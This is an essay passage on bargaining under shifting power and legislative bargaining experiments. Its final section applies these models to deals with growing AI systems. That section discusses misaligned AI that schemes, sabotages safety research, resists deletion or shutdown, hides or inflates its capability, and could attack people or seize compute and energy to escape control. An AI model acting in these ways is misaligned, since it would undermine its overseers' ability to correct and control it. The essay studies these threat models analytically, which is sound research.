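When power grows steadily, holding talks more often makes almost no difference, even though the parties can adjust the terms before power has moved far. Suppose the parties meet twice as often, with half as much growth between meetings and the same total value at stake. At p = 0.7, the limit is then about 0.022 per meeting, or 0.043 over the length of an old round, compared with 0.044 before. If they meet ten times as often, it is 0.042 over the same period. More frequent talks help so little because, although each meeting involves a smaller shift, the rising party also has less to hand over before the next one.

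A sudden jump in power is more dangerous when rounds are short. If a new weapon will become usable between two rounds, the rising party can compensate its opponent with only the surplus from the round just before. Earlier concessions no longer give the opponent a reason to wait. Halving the length of a round therefore halves the largest tolerable jump, to about 0.022.

Shortening rounds is different from making the parties more patient, although modelers often represent both by a discount factor close to 1. If the parties became more patient while power still shifted by the same amount each round, the limit would drop sharply, to about 0.003 at δ = 0.99, because the declining party would care more about being weak in later rounds. Fearon adds that a round in his model has to be long enough for a state to turn new land into military strength, so meeting more often doesn't necessarily shorten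 the rounds.

### Bargaining over power itself

Powell's inequality takes the growth of power as given, but the rising side could offer to limit it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states would fight over a shift that they could negotiate away. He starts with a standard model in which two states divide territory in two rounds and the rising state makes the offers. War is certain if that state's chance of winning increases from p₁ to more than

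[(1 + δ)p₁ + (1 − δ)c]/δ,

where c is the declining state's cost of war. At δ = 0.9, with war costing that state a tenth of everything at stake, a rising state that starts at 30 percent would have to exceed 65 percent. In the endless example above, it would have to exceed only 34.4 percent, because the declining party would suffer from its weakness in every later round instead of just one.

Chadefaux then lets each offer divide military resources as well as territory, and the division of resources determines who would win a war in the next round. Every equilibrium is now peaceful, no matter how fast power would otherwise have shifted. If a state gives up weapons, its opponent doesn't need to trust it, because it will be too weak to demand much more in the next round.

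In the constructed example, suppose that p is 0.7 and would fall by 0.1 a round. The declining party would need 150 percent of the unit to accept, so it fights. If an enforceable limit reduces the fall to 0.02, it accepts 78 percent, and if the limit stops the fall, it accepts 60 percent. The rising party's total payoff is 4 under either limit, as long as the limit stays in force, compared with 2 in a war. A tighter limit reduces its future strength but lets it keep more now, so it has good reason to accept any limit that prevents war.

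Rival states have bargained over power itself. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies. Chadefaux reports that this involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put the French and German coal and steel industries under a common authority that could monitor them and impose fines. These cases don't show that the states would have fought without the agreements. Such limits also may not last. Japan and the United States, which both signed the 1922 treaty, were at war by the end of 1941. Chadefaux suspects that bargains over power are more common than they appear, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may quietly decide not to arm.

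Several things can still prevent a deal:

- Some sources of strength, such as training, morale and knowledge, are hard to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, since they mostly work in combination with material resources that a state can give up.
- A first nuclear weapon is hard to divide. The rising state may have to choose between a limit too weak to reassure its rival and one so strict that it leaves itself exposed.
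- A state that disarms to reassure one neighbor also becomes weaker against others.
- A later government may abandon the limits. Giving up power can also be dangerous for a leader at home. In 1930, an attacker tried to assassinate Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a further naval agreement.

Fearon's peaceful result assumes that both states have the same discount factor. Chadefaux shows that war can also return when a rising state cares less about the future than its rival. In the constructed example, with p at 0.7 and falling by 0.04 a round, the rising party gets only 4 percent of the unit in the first round, 8 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. If its discount factor is 0.5, this peace is worth 0.16 to it. Fighting would be worth 0.4 after a cost of 0.2, so it would rather fight than wait for its share to grow.

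### When the declining side doesn't know what to expect

All these models assume that the parties know each other's strength and aims. Uncertainty can cause wars too, but Powell points out that some wars begin as uncertainty disappears. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, its foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Powell acknowledges that the evidence before summer 1940 also fits another explanation, that Hitler misjudged Britain's willingness to fight.

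A rising state that might be either restrained or aggressive could in principle prevent an attack by promising restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines when such a promise is believable. In the paper, the rising state can commit to restraint by accepting a penalty if it later exploits a decisive advantage. The other state then decides whether to attack first. If an aggressive state would also rather make the promise than face an early war, both types make it, and the other state learns nothing from it. The promise separates the two types only if an aggressive state would rather fight early than either keep the promise and leave its advantage unused or break it and suffer the penalty.

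Even when the declining side attacks, fighting may not solve its problem. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a war ends the bargaining by eliminating one side or fixing what each will get. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this doesn't explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. They model war as a series of battles and let the sides negotiate a settlement throughout.

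## Which equilibrium people reach, in theory and in the laboratory

Fearon's game over territory has a single equilibrium, so its rules and parameter values determine the outcome. Most voting games with an inherited default have several equilibria. In the dollar game, three risk-neutral legislators with a discount factor δ of 0.9 can end up in either a rotating dictatorship or a permanent coalition of two, under the same preferences and voting rule.

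Suppose the default gives 50 cents each to legislators 1 and 2, and legislator 1 is about to propose. If she expects later proposers to keep the even split, as in Baron and Bowen's equilibrium, she keeps it too, because it is worth $5.00 to her and taking the whole dollar is worth $4.00. If she expects them to replace it, as in Kalandrakis's equilibrium, keeping it is worth only about $3.57, so she does better by taking the whole dollar before they do. Either expectation is correct if all the legislators share it.

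Her choice depends on expectations because today's division is tomorrow's default. The deadlock model has several equilibria for a similar reason.

### A list of divisions that enforces itself

Anesi and Seidmann showed that patient legislators can make almost any division of money last. In the 2018 version of their paper, Anesi and Duggan extend this result to other kinds of policy, under any voting rule that gives no party a veto. They start from a short list of outcomes that the parties expect to last. Each outcome must be the best on the list for enough parties to win a vote, and every party must do worse under at least one of the others.

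For example, take the arbitrary division of 50, 30 and 20 cents. Take 2 cents from one legislator and give 1 cent to each of the others. Doing this for each legislator in turn gives a list of three divisions, and each legislator plans to propose a different one:

| Proposer | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | 51 | 31 | 18 |
| Legislator 2 | 48 | 31 | 21 |
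| Legislator 3 | 51 | 28 | 21 |

As in Anesi and Seidmann's example, a default on the list stays forever, and any other default is replaced by the next proposer's division. Under each listed division, two legislators get the largest share they have in any division on the list. They reject every change, because each would then have a one-in-three chance of permanently getting 3 cents less.

That threat costs a legislator an average of only 1 cent a round, so it works only if she is very patient. Legislator 3 has the most to gain from a breach, since she could turn 21 cents into a whole dollar for one round. She refuses to breach if δ/(1 − δ) is above 79, or equivalently if δ is above 0.9875. Taking 10 cents instead of 2 from each legislator in turn lowers the required δ to about 0.94, but it moves the lasting divisions further from 50, 30 and 20.

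The same method works near any division that gives everyone something. Because the size of the transfer can vary continuously, there is a continuum of equilibria near each such division.

When policy isn't just a division of money, Anesi and Duggan need a condition to replace these transfers. They consider a coalition that would still win a vote if any one member left. Small changes in policy must be able to raise or lower each member's payoff independently of the other members' payoffs. In mathematical terms, the gradients of the members' utility functions must be linearly independent. They must remain so if any outsider takes the place of one particular member. (A slightly different condition covers three legislators who must divide the whole dollar, because no change can then raise all three shares at once.)

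A budget with a separate project for each district easily meets the condition, but a policy consisting only of a pension level and a tax rate usually doesn't. With 101 members and majority rule, the coalition has 52 members, so policy must have at least 52 dimensions. With that many dimensions, the condition holds almost everywhere, and patient parties can settle arbitrarily close to almost any policy.

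Theorists usually construct one equilibrium and study how it changes with patience or the voting rule. Anesi and Duggan warn that conclusions reached this way may depend on which equilibrium the theorist chose. Considering only equilibria with efficient outcomes doesn't solve this problem, because under a second condition a continuum of those exists too.

### Where the method fails

The method doesn't work for a single issue with single-peaked preferences and majority rule. A list of two policies fails because any two majorities share a member, who would get her best outcome from both policies and so face no punishment. A list of three policies on a line fails because the majority that likes the leftmost policy best and the majority that likes the rightmost best also share a member. She would have to like both ends equally and better than the middle, which is impossible if her preferences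 have a single peak. This fits Zápal's results, in which several equilibria differ in who moderates but policy still moves to the median, though it doesn't prove that only the median policy can last.

A veto player also prevents the parties from using such a list. Every winning coalition includes her, so every outcome on the list would have to be her best. In *Dynamic bargaining and stability with veto players*, Anesi and Duggan (2017) find that the lasting outcomes in games with a veto player match the von Neumann–Morgenstern solution, an older concept of stability, when the number of possible outcomes is limited, players are patient and certain voting rules apply.

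### Why small shocks guarantee an equilibrium

Anesi and Duggan prove that an equilibrium exists only for sufficiently patient parties that can build such a list. In *Dynamic Legislative Policy Making*, Duggan and Kalandrakis get a more general result by adding small random shocks to preferences and to the default. Each round's default is then only approximately the previous round's outcome.

The shocks restore the continuity that the standard existence proofs require. Without them, a tiny change in the default can greatly change its value. Suppose a default of 30 cents or more has a continuation value of $3.00 for a legislator because it preserves her coalition, while any smaller amount is worth $2.00. Reducing her default from 30 to 29.9 cents then costs her a dollar.

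Now suppose chance moves each default up or down by as much as a cent, with every change in that range equally likely. The value of a planned default then falls gradually as the default gets smaller, instead of dropping suddenly. A planned default of 30 cents has an even chance of preserving the coalition, so it is worth $2.50. A planned default of 29.9 cents has a 45 percent chance, so it is worth $2.45.

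Duggan and Kalandrakis prove that an equilibrium exists however small the shocks are. The 2010 version of their paper adds conditions under which each equilibrium has a single long-run pattern of outcomes, regardless of the starting default. Two equilibria of the same game may still have different long-run patterns, so including shocks in the model isn't enough to predict which pattern will occur.

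### What the default can't record

Players using Markov strategies cannot punish a failed attempt to break an agreement, because the attempt leaves the default unchanged. Restricting players to these strategies still rules out far fewer outcomes than one might expect, because they can tell from the default whether the last agreement is in force. For example, they keep to the agreement when the default is a division on the list above, such as 51, 31 and 18 cents, and bargain again when it isn't.

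Reopened bargaining can hurt any legislator, not just the one who broke the agreement. Sharing therefore requires legislators to be much more patient than under permanent banishment, where a δ above 2/3 is enough. If a list must leave each of three legislators with at least a quarter of the dollar at all times, δ must be above about 0.94. The main experiments on the dollar game used δ values from 0.75 to 0.83.

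### Limiting the available divisions

Battaglini and Palfrey ran what they describe as the first experiment on games of this type, with students at Princeton University. Committees of three divided 60 units in each round. Every member entered a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and the committee chose between it and the default by majority vote. The first default was random. A die roll decided whether another round followed, and members changed committees after each game.

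In two of the five sessions, committees could choose from only four divisions, and the chance of another round was 3/4. One division always gave each member 20 units. In one version of the game, the other three divisions gave 30 each to two members and nothing to the third. In the other version, they gave 30 to one member and 15 to each of the others.

If members vote for their own immediate gain, equal shares should lose to any alternative in the version with splits of 30, 30 and 0, and win every vote in the version with splits of 30, 15 and 15. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that forward-looking, self-interested members would vote the same way. In their equilibrium, however, no member proposes equal shares when the default is unequal. The table shows the theoretical predictions in brackets.

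| | Alternatives of 30, 30 and 0 | Alternatives of 30, 15 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares as a percentage of all outcomes | 8% | 63% |
| Chance that equal shares last another round | 51% (0%) | 94% (100%) |
| Chance that another unequal division follows an unequal one | Nearly 100% (100%) | 70% (100%) |

A constant taste for fairness can't explain the difference between 8 and 63 percent, because equal shares were available in both versions. Members mostly voted for equal shares when they gained by it. When an equal share gave them 20 units and the alternative gave them 15, they chose equal shares 95 percent of the time. When the alternative gave them 30 and left another member with nothing, they chose it in 68 of 80 votes.

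Members departed from the theory most in their proposals. When the default was 30, 15 and 15, the two members with 15 units proposed equal shares 37 percent of the time instead of proposing 30 for themselves. For a risk-neutral member, this was only a small mistake. By Battaglini and Palfrey's formulas, equal shares are worth 80 units over the expected rest of the game. Proposing 30 for herself is worth only 84, because the other member with 15 units is indifferent and accepts half the time. A member who wanted to avoid the risk of rejection might well propose equal shares.

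### Rotation against sharing

In the other three sessions, members could propose any division of the 60 units into whole numbers. The chance of another round, δ, was 5/6 (about 0.83) in one session and 3/4 in the other two. In the equilibrium with risk-neutral members, one member holds most of the money in almost every round at either value of δ.

The table groups the outcomes into three types. "Persistence" is the chance that the next division is of the same type, even if different members benefit. The fitted model, explained below, allows for risk aversion and mistakes.

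| Type of division | δ | Share of outcomes | Persistence | Persistence in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member has most of the money | 0.83 | 11% | 53% | 3% |
| One member has most of the money | 0.75 | 26% | 67% | 70% |
| Two members share most of it | 0.83 | 46% | 79% | 79% |
| Two members share most of it | 0.75 | 64% | 80% | 60% |
| All three have roughly equal shares | 0.83 | 43% | 88% | 96% |
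| All three have roughly equal shares | 0.75 | 10% | 42% | 56% |

Rotating dictatorship describes these committees poorly. They seldom gave one member most of the money, and the patient committees often moved away from such a division. Patience also made a difference, contrary to the prediction. Roughly equal divisions were four times as common in the patient committees as in the less patient ones, and about twice as likely to last another round. The same two members stayed together in 56 percent of cases in the patient committees, compared with 35 percent in the less patient ones.

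All the patient committees came from a single session, so habits that developed among those participants could account for part of these differences. But in Nunnari's later experiment with a veto player, three-way sharing also lasted longer in patient committees, which makes a real effect of patience more likely.

Members in these sessions voted for the option that gave them more in the current round 92 percent of the time at δ = 0.75 and 83 percent at δ = 0.83. With only four possible divisions, the figure was 96 percent. These figures don't show that members ignored the future. In the games with four options, a forward-looking member should vote exactly as a short-sighted one would.

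Differences in proposals give better evidence of foresight. When the default was roughly equal, members of the patient committees proposed to keep it that way about two-thirds of the time. Members of the less patient committees rarely proposed roughly equal shares, whatever the default was. Members who cared only about the current round would have had no reason to propose differently when another round was more likely. Most votes that went against a member's immediate self-interest were votes to keep roughly equal shares.

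### How much risk aversion explains

Battaglini and Palfrey explain the sharing by risk aversion. They measure it with the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where x is a member's units in the round and γ is zero for someone who is risk-neutral. Their computed equilibrium for very risk-averse members, with γ at 0.95 and δ at 0.83, shows how equal shares can survive. If one member has most of the money, the next division is usually an even split between two members. An even split between two leads to roughly equal shares about 20 percent of the time, and roughly equal shares last another round 98 percent of the time. A member who breaks equality therefore risks several rounds with nothing.

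To estimate γ from the experiment, Battaglini and Palfrey assumed that members choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. The estimate from all three sessions was about 0.5, which corresponds to square-root utility. A member with this utility would value 15 units for certain as much as a 50% chance of getting all 60. The data clearly reject risk neutrality, and estimates from auctions and lottery experiments are similar.

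The fitted model reproduces the main effect of patience, but it underestimates how long the two-member divisions last at δ = 0.75. It also predicts that patient committees would almost always move away from a division that favored one member, although they did so only about half the time, a comparison based on just 36 observations.

Participants also received their total earnings from every round and game. Someone who cares only about the final payment can make up for a bad round with a good one, so she has less reason to avoid swings in earnings than in the model. The estimate may therefore reflect a dislike of being left out, or habits of cooperation, as well as risk aversion about money.

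### Public and private messages

Communication can change the outcome without changing anyone's payoffs. Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2017) tested this in *Durable coalitions and communication*. Committees of three again divided 60 tokens, worth $3, with an 80 percent chance of another round. Some committees couldn't communicate, while members of others could send messages before each proposal, either privately to one other member or publicly to both.

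The table uses definitions from the experiment's online appendix. A three-way division gives everyone at least 15 tokens. A two-way division gives at least 20 to each of two members and fewer than 15 to the third. Here, persistence means exactly the same division stays in force for another round.

| | No messages | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee decisions observed | 328 | 472 | 252 |
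| One member has at least 50 tokens | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Two-way division | 36% | 58% | 7% |
| Three-way division | 56% | 34% | 92% |
| Exactly 20 tokens each | 49% | 31% | 90% |
| Persistence of two-way divisions | 19% | 56% | 17% |
| Persistence of three-way divisions | 83% | 79% | 94% |

Private messages helped two members form a lasting coalition against the third. After adjusting for the length of the game, two-way coalitions lasted about 1.6 rounds longer with private messages than with none. Public messages made three-way coalitions last about 2.5 rounds longer. Private messages had no clear effect on the duration of three-way coalitions, and public messages had none on that of two-way coalitions, which were rare when everyone could read the discussion.

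Baron and Bowen had shown that, at δ = 0.8, a permanent even split between two risk-neutral members is an equilibrium. But when members could not send messages, only 19 percent of two-way divisions survived unchanged for another round. The members who shared the money needed some reason to expect loyalty from each other. When members could send private messages, 71 percent of these coalitions kept the same two members for another round, although some changed the exact shares.

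The simplest explanation for these results is that messages help people agree on which equilibrium to expect. A fixed degree of risk aversion or concern for fairness would affect members in all three treatments, so it can't easily explain why three-way divisions ranged from 34 to 92 percent of outcomes. Public messages may also create social pressure, because a member who proposes to exclude someone has to do so in front of that person. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this pressure from that of coordination.

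When members could message each other privately, three-way divisions were more common if the proposer had suggested 20 tokens each in discussion, and less common if she had suggested 30, 30 and 0. The suggestions may not have caused this difference, since proposers who already planned to share equally may have been more likely to mention it.

Baron and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for persistence, that people stick with whatever numbers they see first. A member's share in the computer's initial default had no significant effect on her share in the second round in any treatment, after accounting for the division the committee had adopted in the first.

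### Do people remember who left them out?

An inherited default contains some information about the past, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the default or to their memories. *Persistence of power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman, 2020) avoids this problem by studying a different game. In one treatment, a randomly chosen proposer divided a fresh budget of 200 tokens in each round, regardless of what had happened in the previous round. If the committee rejected an offer, that round's budget shrank by 20 percent and a randomly chosen proposer made the next offer. Once an offer passed, there was a 70 percent chance of another round.

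The experiment involved 105 New York University students across two treatments, in committees of three that could send public or private messages. The rules carried nothing over from one round to the next. If strategies ignore the past, a proposer who needs one partner should be equally likely to choose either of the other members. Instead, participants punished exclusion and returned favors. When a member who had been left out became the proposer and formed a two-member majority, she excluded the previous proposer 83 percent of the time. When a former partner did so, she included the previous proposer 82 percent of the time.

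In the other treatment, a successful proposer could keep her position if a majority agreed. Members who ignored the past should have voted her out immediately to get a chance to propose. Instead, 92 percent of the committees kept the same proposer for the first four rounds, often because she continued to share with the same partner.

Repetition also changed how the money was divided. When groups bargain only once under similar rules, a majority leaves someone out in about 65 to 90 percent of agreements, depending on the experiment. In the treatment with random proposers, this happened in only 28 percent of agreements, and most agreements gave all three members substantial shares. Participants more likely shared because they expected fairness to bring rewards later than because they had a fixed taste for equality, which should have led them to share in the single games too.

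Agranov and colleagues also tried adding risk aversion or a concern for fairness to the theory, while still assuming that players' strategies do not depend on the past. Neither change explained the overall pattern. A concern for fairness could explain some of the three-way sharing, but not the equal splits between two members that left the third with nothing.

Even a very short memory would be enough to support the observed behavior. If members know only who most recently broke the expected pattern, they can exclude that person until someone else breaks it. Agranov and colleagues prove that patient members can then sustain any division. At the patience levels in the experiment, the sustainable outcomes include equal shares, a permanent two-member coalition and everything for one person. Memory can therefore explain why sharing lasts, but not who is included. Messages and ideas about fairness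 may matter more for that choice, since equal shares are easy to suggest and check.

It is less certain that people rely on memory as much when they inherit a default. In Battaglini and Palfrey's game with splits of 30, 30 and 0, members who had money and proposed one of these splits kept the same partner 76 percent of the time. They may have been rewarding each other's loyalty, or following a simple rule of keeping the current coalition, which requires no memory beyond the default. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing committees whose 30, 30 and 0 default was picked by the computer with committees that chose the same division themselves after one member had betrayed another.

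## Settlements with AI systems that grow stronger

The participants in these experiments had the same abilities throughout, but AI systems improve from year to year, so people who make an agreement with one may later have to renegotiate with a much stronger system. Several authors have asked whether such agreements could hold. They mostly consider misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, and assume that such a system chooses whatever best serves its goals. Their arguments apply whether or not the system is conscious. They say little about what happens when one agreement becomes the default for the next, so we can only infer that from the voting and conflict models.

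### Why people might not trust a growing system

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies the commitment problem to AI systems with roughly human-level abilities. If people expect a system to abandon a bargain once it could get more by fighting, they have a reason to act while they are still stronger. Goldstein expects large shifts in power because more data and computing power reliably improve AI systems, some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and systems that help build better ones could speed up this improvement. Sudden jumps may be the most dangerous, since Fearon found that gradual shifts leave room for peace.

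Some of the things the two sides would bargain over are themselves sources of power, such as Goldstein's examples of a right to self-improvement and an off switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right shifts some power. Fearon's model gives more reason for hope, because in it small enough concessions keep the peace. An off switch that either works or doesn't is harder to divide, like the mountain pass in the example of two states.

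Goldstein's main remedy is to limit how fast capabilities grow, partly by restricting the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. A second remedy is to make peace more valuable through trade.

### Trade in small steps

Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop the argument for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The law now treats AI systems as property, so an owner can delete or retrain a misaligned one at will. The system therefore has little to lose by resisting. In their illustrative game, people and the system each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone. But each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000.

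Promising not to delete the system is unlikely to solve this. The promise benefits the system only at people's expense, so people will be tempted to withdraw it, especially as they watch the system grow stronger. The parties can't rely on a contract not to attack each other either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the contract.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system could then trade a vaccine design for computing power, and later trade another design. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. The table shows one side's payoffs.

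| | The other side attacks | The other side trades |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000, and the game ends | 5,000, and the game ends |
| Trade | 0, and the game ends | 3 for each trade |

After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack. The rights are credible because people who withdrew them would lose the later trades, whereas a promise not to delete the system has no such protection.

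The result depends on patience, though. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. With their numbers, more trades may not be enough, because the discounted value of even an endless series can't exceed 3/(1 − δ). This limit is above 5,000 only if the discount factor δ from one trade to the next is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trading forever is worth only 3,000. If the parties trade every day, 0.9994 amounts to about 0.80 a year, which is an easy condition to meet. If they trade once a year, it is extremely hard to meet. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why frequent trade could help, since each extra trade adds to the value of peace, even though holding talks more often did almost nothing to offset a steady shift in power.

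Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, so each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other. If trade is worth V in total and a side thinks the other will trade with probability q, trading is the better choice when

q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

Each side has to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will cooperate when V is 5,001, but only 17 percent sure when V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore favor granting the rights early, before any system is dangerous, as a costly signal that people intend to cooperate. They acknowledge that this could be irreversible, but expect people to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something frightening enough. But the easier the rights are to withdraw, the less they reassure the system.

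### Making deals while the systems are weak

An early system may have more reason to accept a deal than its successors will. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris consider misaligned systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system can expect its developers to replace it soon, possibly with a system that has different goals. It could help its successor take over, but it can't make an agreement with a system that doesn't exist yet, whereas it can negotiate with people now.

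People might pay an early AI system to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests and could buy computing power on its behalf. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the system kept its side of the deal. The system would then benefit if people stayed in control. In the power-shift models, a later system is the rising party, and people and the early system are both declining.

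In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*, Finnveden (2025) explains why differences among AI systems matter. Systems with different goals may compete with one another, and people can offer some of them better terms than a rival system would. If all AI systems acted as one party, all people as another, and both valued every extra unit of resources equally, one side's gain would be the other's loss and they would have nothing to trade.

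The share of resources needed for a settlement also rises quickly with a system's strength. Finnveden supposes that people sincerely offer half of all future resources. If there is a 50 percent chance that they follow through, and the system halves the value again because it can't fully trust the evidence, the offer is worth 12.5 percent of those resources to the system. That might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of success. With the same discounts, a system with a 1 percent chance would need an offer of about 4 percent.

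The period when developers need to pay an AI system and can still afford to could be short. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that if capabilities grow very fast, developers may go almost directly from a system they can control without paying it to one they can't afford to pay. A badly designed offer can also encourage the behavior it is meant to expose. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) gives the example of paying $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which might lead a system to scheme more and keep records to sell.

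### When a system no longer needs the arrangement

The central objection to all these settlements is that a system may grow stronger than its partners. A comment on the online introduction to *Will AI and humanity go to war?* compares people to ants, for whom negotiating with humans would be only a small part of surviving. Goldstein largely accepts this limit and restricts the analysis to systems with human-level power, because conflict does less damage as one side becomes vastly stronger. Salib and Goldstein likewise accept that contract rights wouldn't restrain a system that could defeat people with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from them.

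Expecting that point can lead to an attack long before anyone reaches it. Suppose neither side in the trading game discounts the future, but after each trade there is a probability h that the system no longer needs people, who then get nothing. People can expect 1/h trades, worth 3/h to them in total. If h is above 0.06 percent, this is less than the 5,000 they could get from a successful surprise attack. If both sides knew in advance which trade would be the last, they wouldn't trade at all. Each would attack instead of making the last trade, so each would want to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the start. Similarly, a known last round removed voters' protection against a permanent proposer.

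Salib and Goldstein's main reply is comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, a system that is better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its servers so that it can use its scarce computing power for something more valuable. This works only if the scarce resource is one that people can live without, such as AI chips. If the limit were energy, which people also need, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the system would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply. They add that a more capable system might solve the energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion.

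Comparative advantage explains why the lawyer hires the accountant, but the objection is about why she doesn't take his savings. Trade has to be worth more to the system than anything it could seize. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade becomes more valuable as systems improve, but the same may be true of seizure. If better methods let a system do ten times as much with every chip, an hour of human maintenance that keeps a chip running becomes ten times as valuable to it, and so does every chip it could take from people.

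A settlement could also last if conflict stayed harmful to the AI system, even after people stopped being useful to it. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or a way to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing those chips might hurt the system far more than it would hurt people. But these threats would work only while the system couldn't disable them, so people would have to improve their defenses as fast as the system improved.

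People could also try to stop the system from outgrowing them. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on duties, such as not improving itself without human oversight and disclosing how it uses computing power. They would not give it a general right to privacy or to copy itself. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system escape control, since a violation might do no immediate harm. Fines can deter a system that owns property because it has something to lose. This approach is convincing only while people can still detect violations and collect the fines.

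Early deals avoid part of the objection because they don't rely on a stronger system to honor them. If an early system reveals a hidden flaw in its successor's training, people can use that information even if no later system ever keeps a promise. But they have to act on it before the successor becomes too strong to correct, because the deal offers no protection after that.

### A grant of computing power that continues by default

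Computing power would be a natural thing to offer an AI system in these settlements. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists its allocation among the things AI systems might bargain over. An agreement to provide it could be permanent, expire after a set term, or adjust to the system's measured capability.

In this constructed case, people have 100 units of computing power to divide each year. They grant an AI system some units for its own purposes and keep the rest. If relations break down, the conflict permanently destroys 20 units, and the winner keeps the other 80 in every later year. If the system would win with probability p, a breakdown is worth an average of 80p units a year to the system and 80(1 − p) to people. At current strengths, both sides therefore prefer any grant between 80p and 80p + 20 to a breakdown.

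| Chance that the system would win | Grants that both sides prefer to a breakdown | Permanent grant of 25 | Grant that expires each year | Grant tied to measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 to 28 | Stays at 25 | New deal, from 8 to 28 | 18 |
| 25% | 20 to 40 | Stays at 25 | New deal, from 20 to 40 | 30 |
| 50% | 40 to 60 | New deal, from 40 to 60 | New deal, from 40 to 60 | 50 |

The permanent grant stays at 25 until both sides agree to change it. When the system has a 10 percent chance of winning, this default prevents people from using their strength to cut the grant to 8, if they keep their word. When the system's chance reaches 50 percent, the default no longer protects people, because the system would get 40 from a breakdown and can refuse to continue with 25. This differs from the voting models, where a default protects a weak party because a stronger one has to obey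 the rules.

The parties would also have to decide whether the system's work continues by default. If only the grant of computing power continues, the system can stop working and keep the computing power. People would then have to make another concession at the next meeting to get the same work.

Expiry lets people correct an overgenerous grant or stop paying a system no longer in use. But without a new deal the system gets nothing, and it would prefer a breakdown to that. The parties therefore have to agree again every year, and whichever side makes the offer can take the 20 units saved by avoiding conflict. As the system grows, the grant rises from 8 to 20 to 40 if people make the offers, and from 28 to 40 to 60 if the system does. People who expect to lose the power to make offers would be wise to settle more of the later terms in advance.

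The last column sets the grant at 80p + 10, the middle of the acceptable range. The grant rises with the system's strength without further bargaining. It stays within the range if it is off by no more than 10 units in either direction, which corresponds to an error of 12.5 percentage points in the estimate of p. A larger error can leave the system with less than it would get from a breakdown. For example, if its true chance of winning is 50 percent but the estimate is 35 percent, it gets 38 units when a breakdown is worth 40.

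A system that gets more for being stronger has a reason to exaggerate its strength or increase it. People could instead reduce the grant when capability passes an agreed limit, but then the system would have a reason to hide what it can do. Capability is a worse indicator than the unemployment rate because the system may be able to manipulate it in either direction.

Capability is hard to measure even if nobody manipulates it. Goldstein notes that there is no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict, and that several papers have found systematic flaws in the design of such tests. AI systems can also use surprising strategies in situations unlike the ones developers tested them in.

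The case so far compares only current strengths. If people expect the system to grow stronger, they may prefer a breakdown now to any of the three grants. Suppose the system has a 10 percent chance of winning this year, and that chance will then rise once and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting now is worth 720 units to people. Even if people kept all 100 units this year and set the terms every year afterward, they would choose peace only if the system's chance rose to no more than 39 percent. If the system set the later terms, the limit would be 14 percent. Changing how the grant renews can solve this problem only if it also changes who sets the later terms or how fast the system grows.

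The grant itself may speed up that growth. Suppose that each unit granted raises the system's chance of winning by half a percentage point a year. A permanent grant of 25 then raises that chance from 10 to 35 percent in two years. A breakdown is now worth 28 units to the system, more than the grant. People could reduce the danger by restricting what the system may do with its computing power, for example by banning its use for self-improvement, but they would still have to detect violations. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, the riskiest payments are those that a system can use freely and that give it lasting influence, although an ambitious system may also value these payments most.

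### Where the models fit badly

The models assume that the parties stay the same from round to round, but an AI company may replace a system within months, and the successor may have different goals. If the computing grant belongs to the retired system, the successor has no stake in keeping the agreement. If the successor inherits the grant, the original system may have had little reason to accept it. The parties could also bargain over what the successor will be like, whereas legislators in the voting models can't choose the preferences of whoever votes next. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a jointly trained successor as a possible subject of negotiation, and suggests that systems might make partial commitments by handing later decisions to successors with particular goals.

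Copies raise a similar problem within a single round. According to Transformer, it is unclear whether a deal with one chat instance would bind the others. This matters less when people want evidence of misalignment, which one instance can reveal. A promise not to take over is useful only if almost every instance that could do harm keeps it. A short, renewable deal is also less exposed to the risk that a system's goals will change after it agrees.

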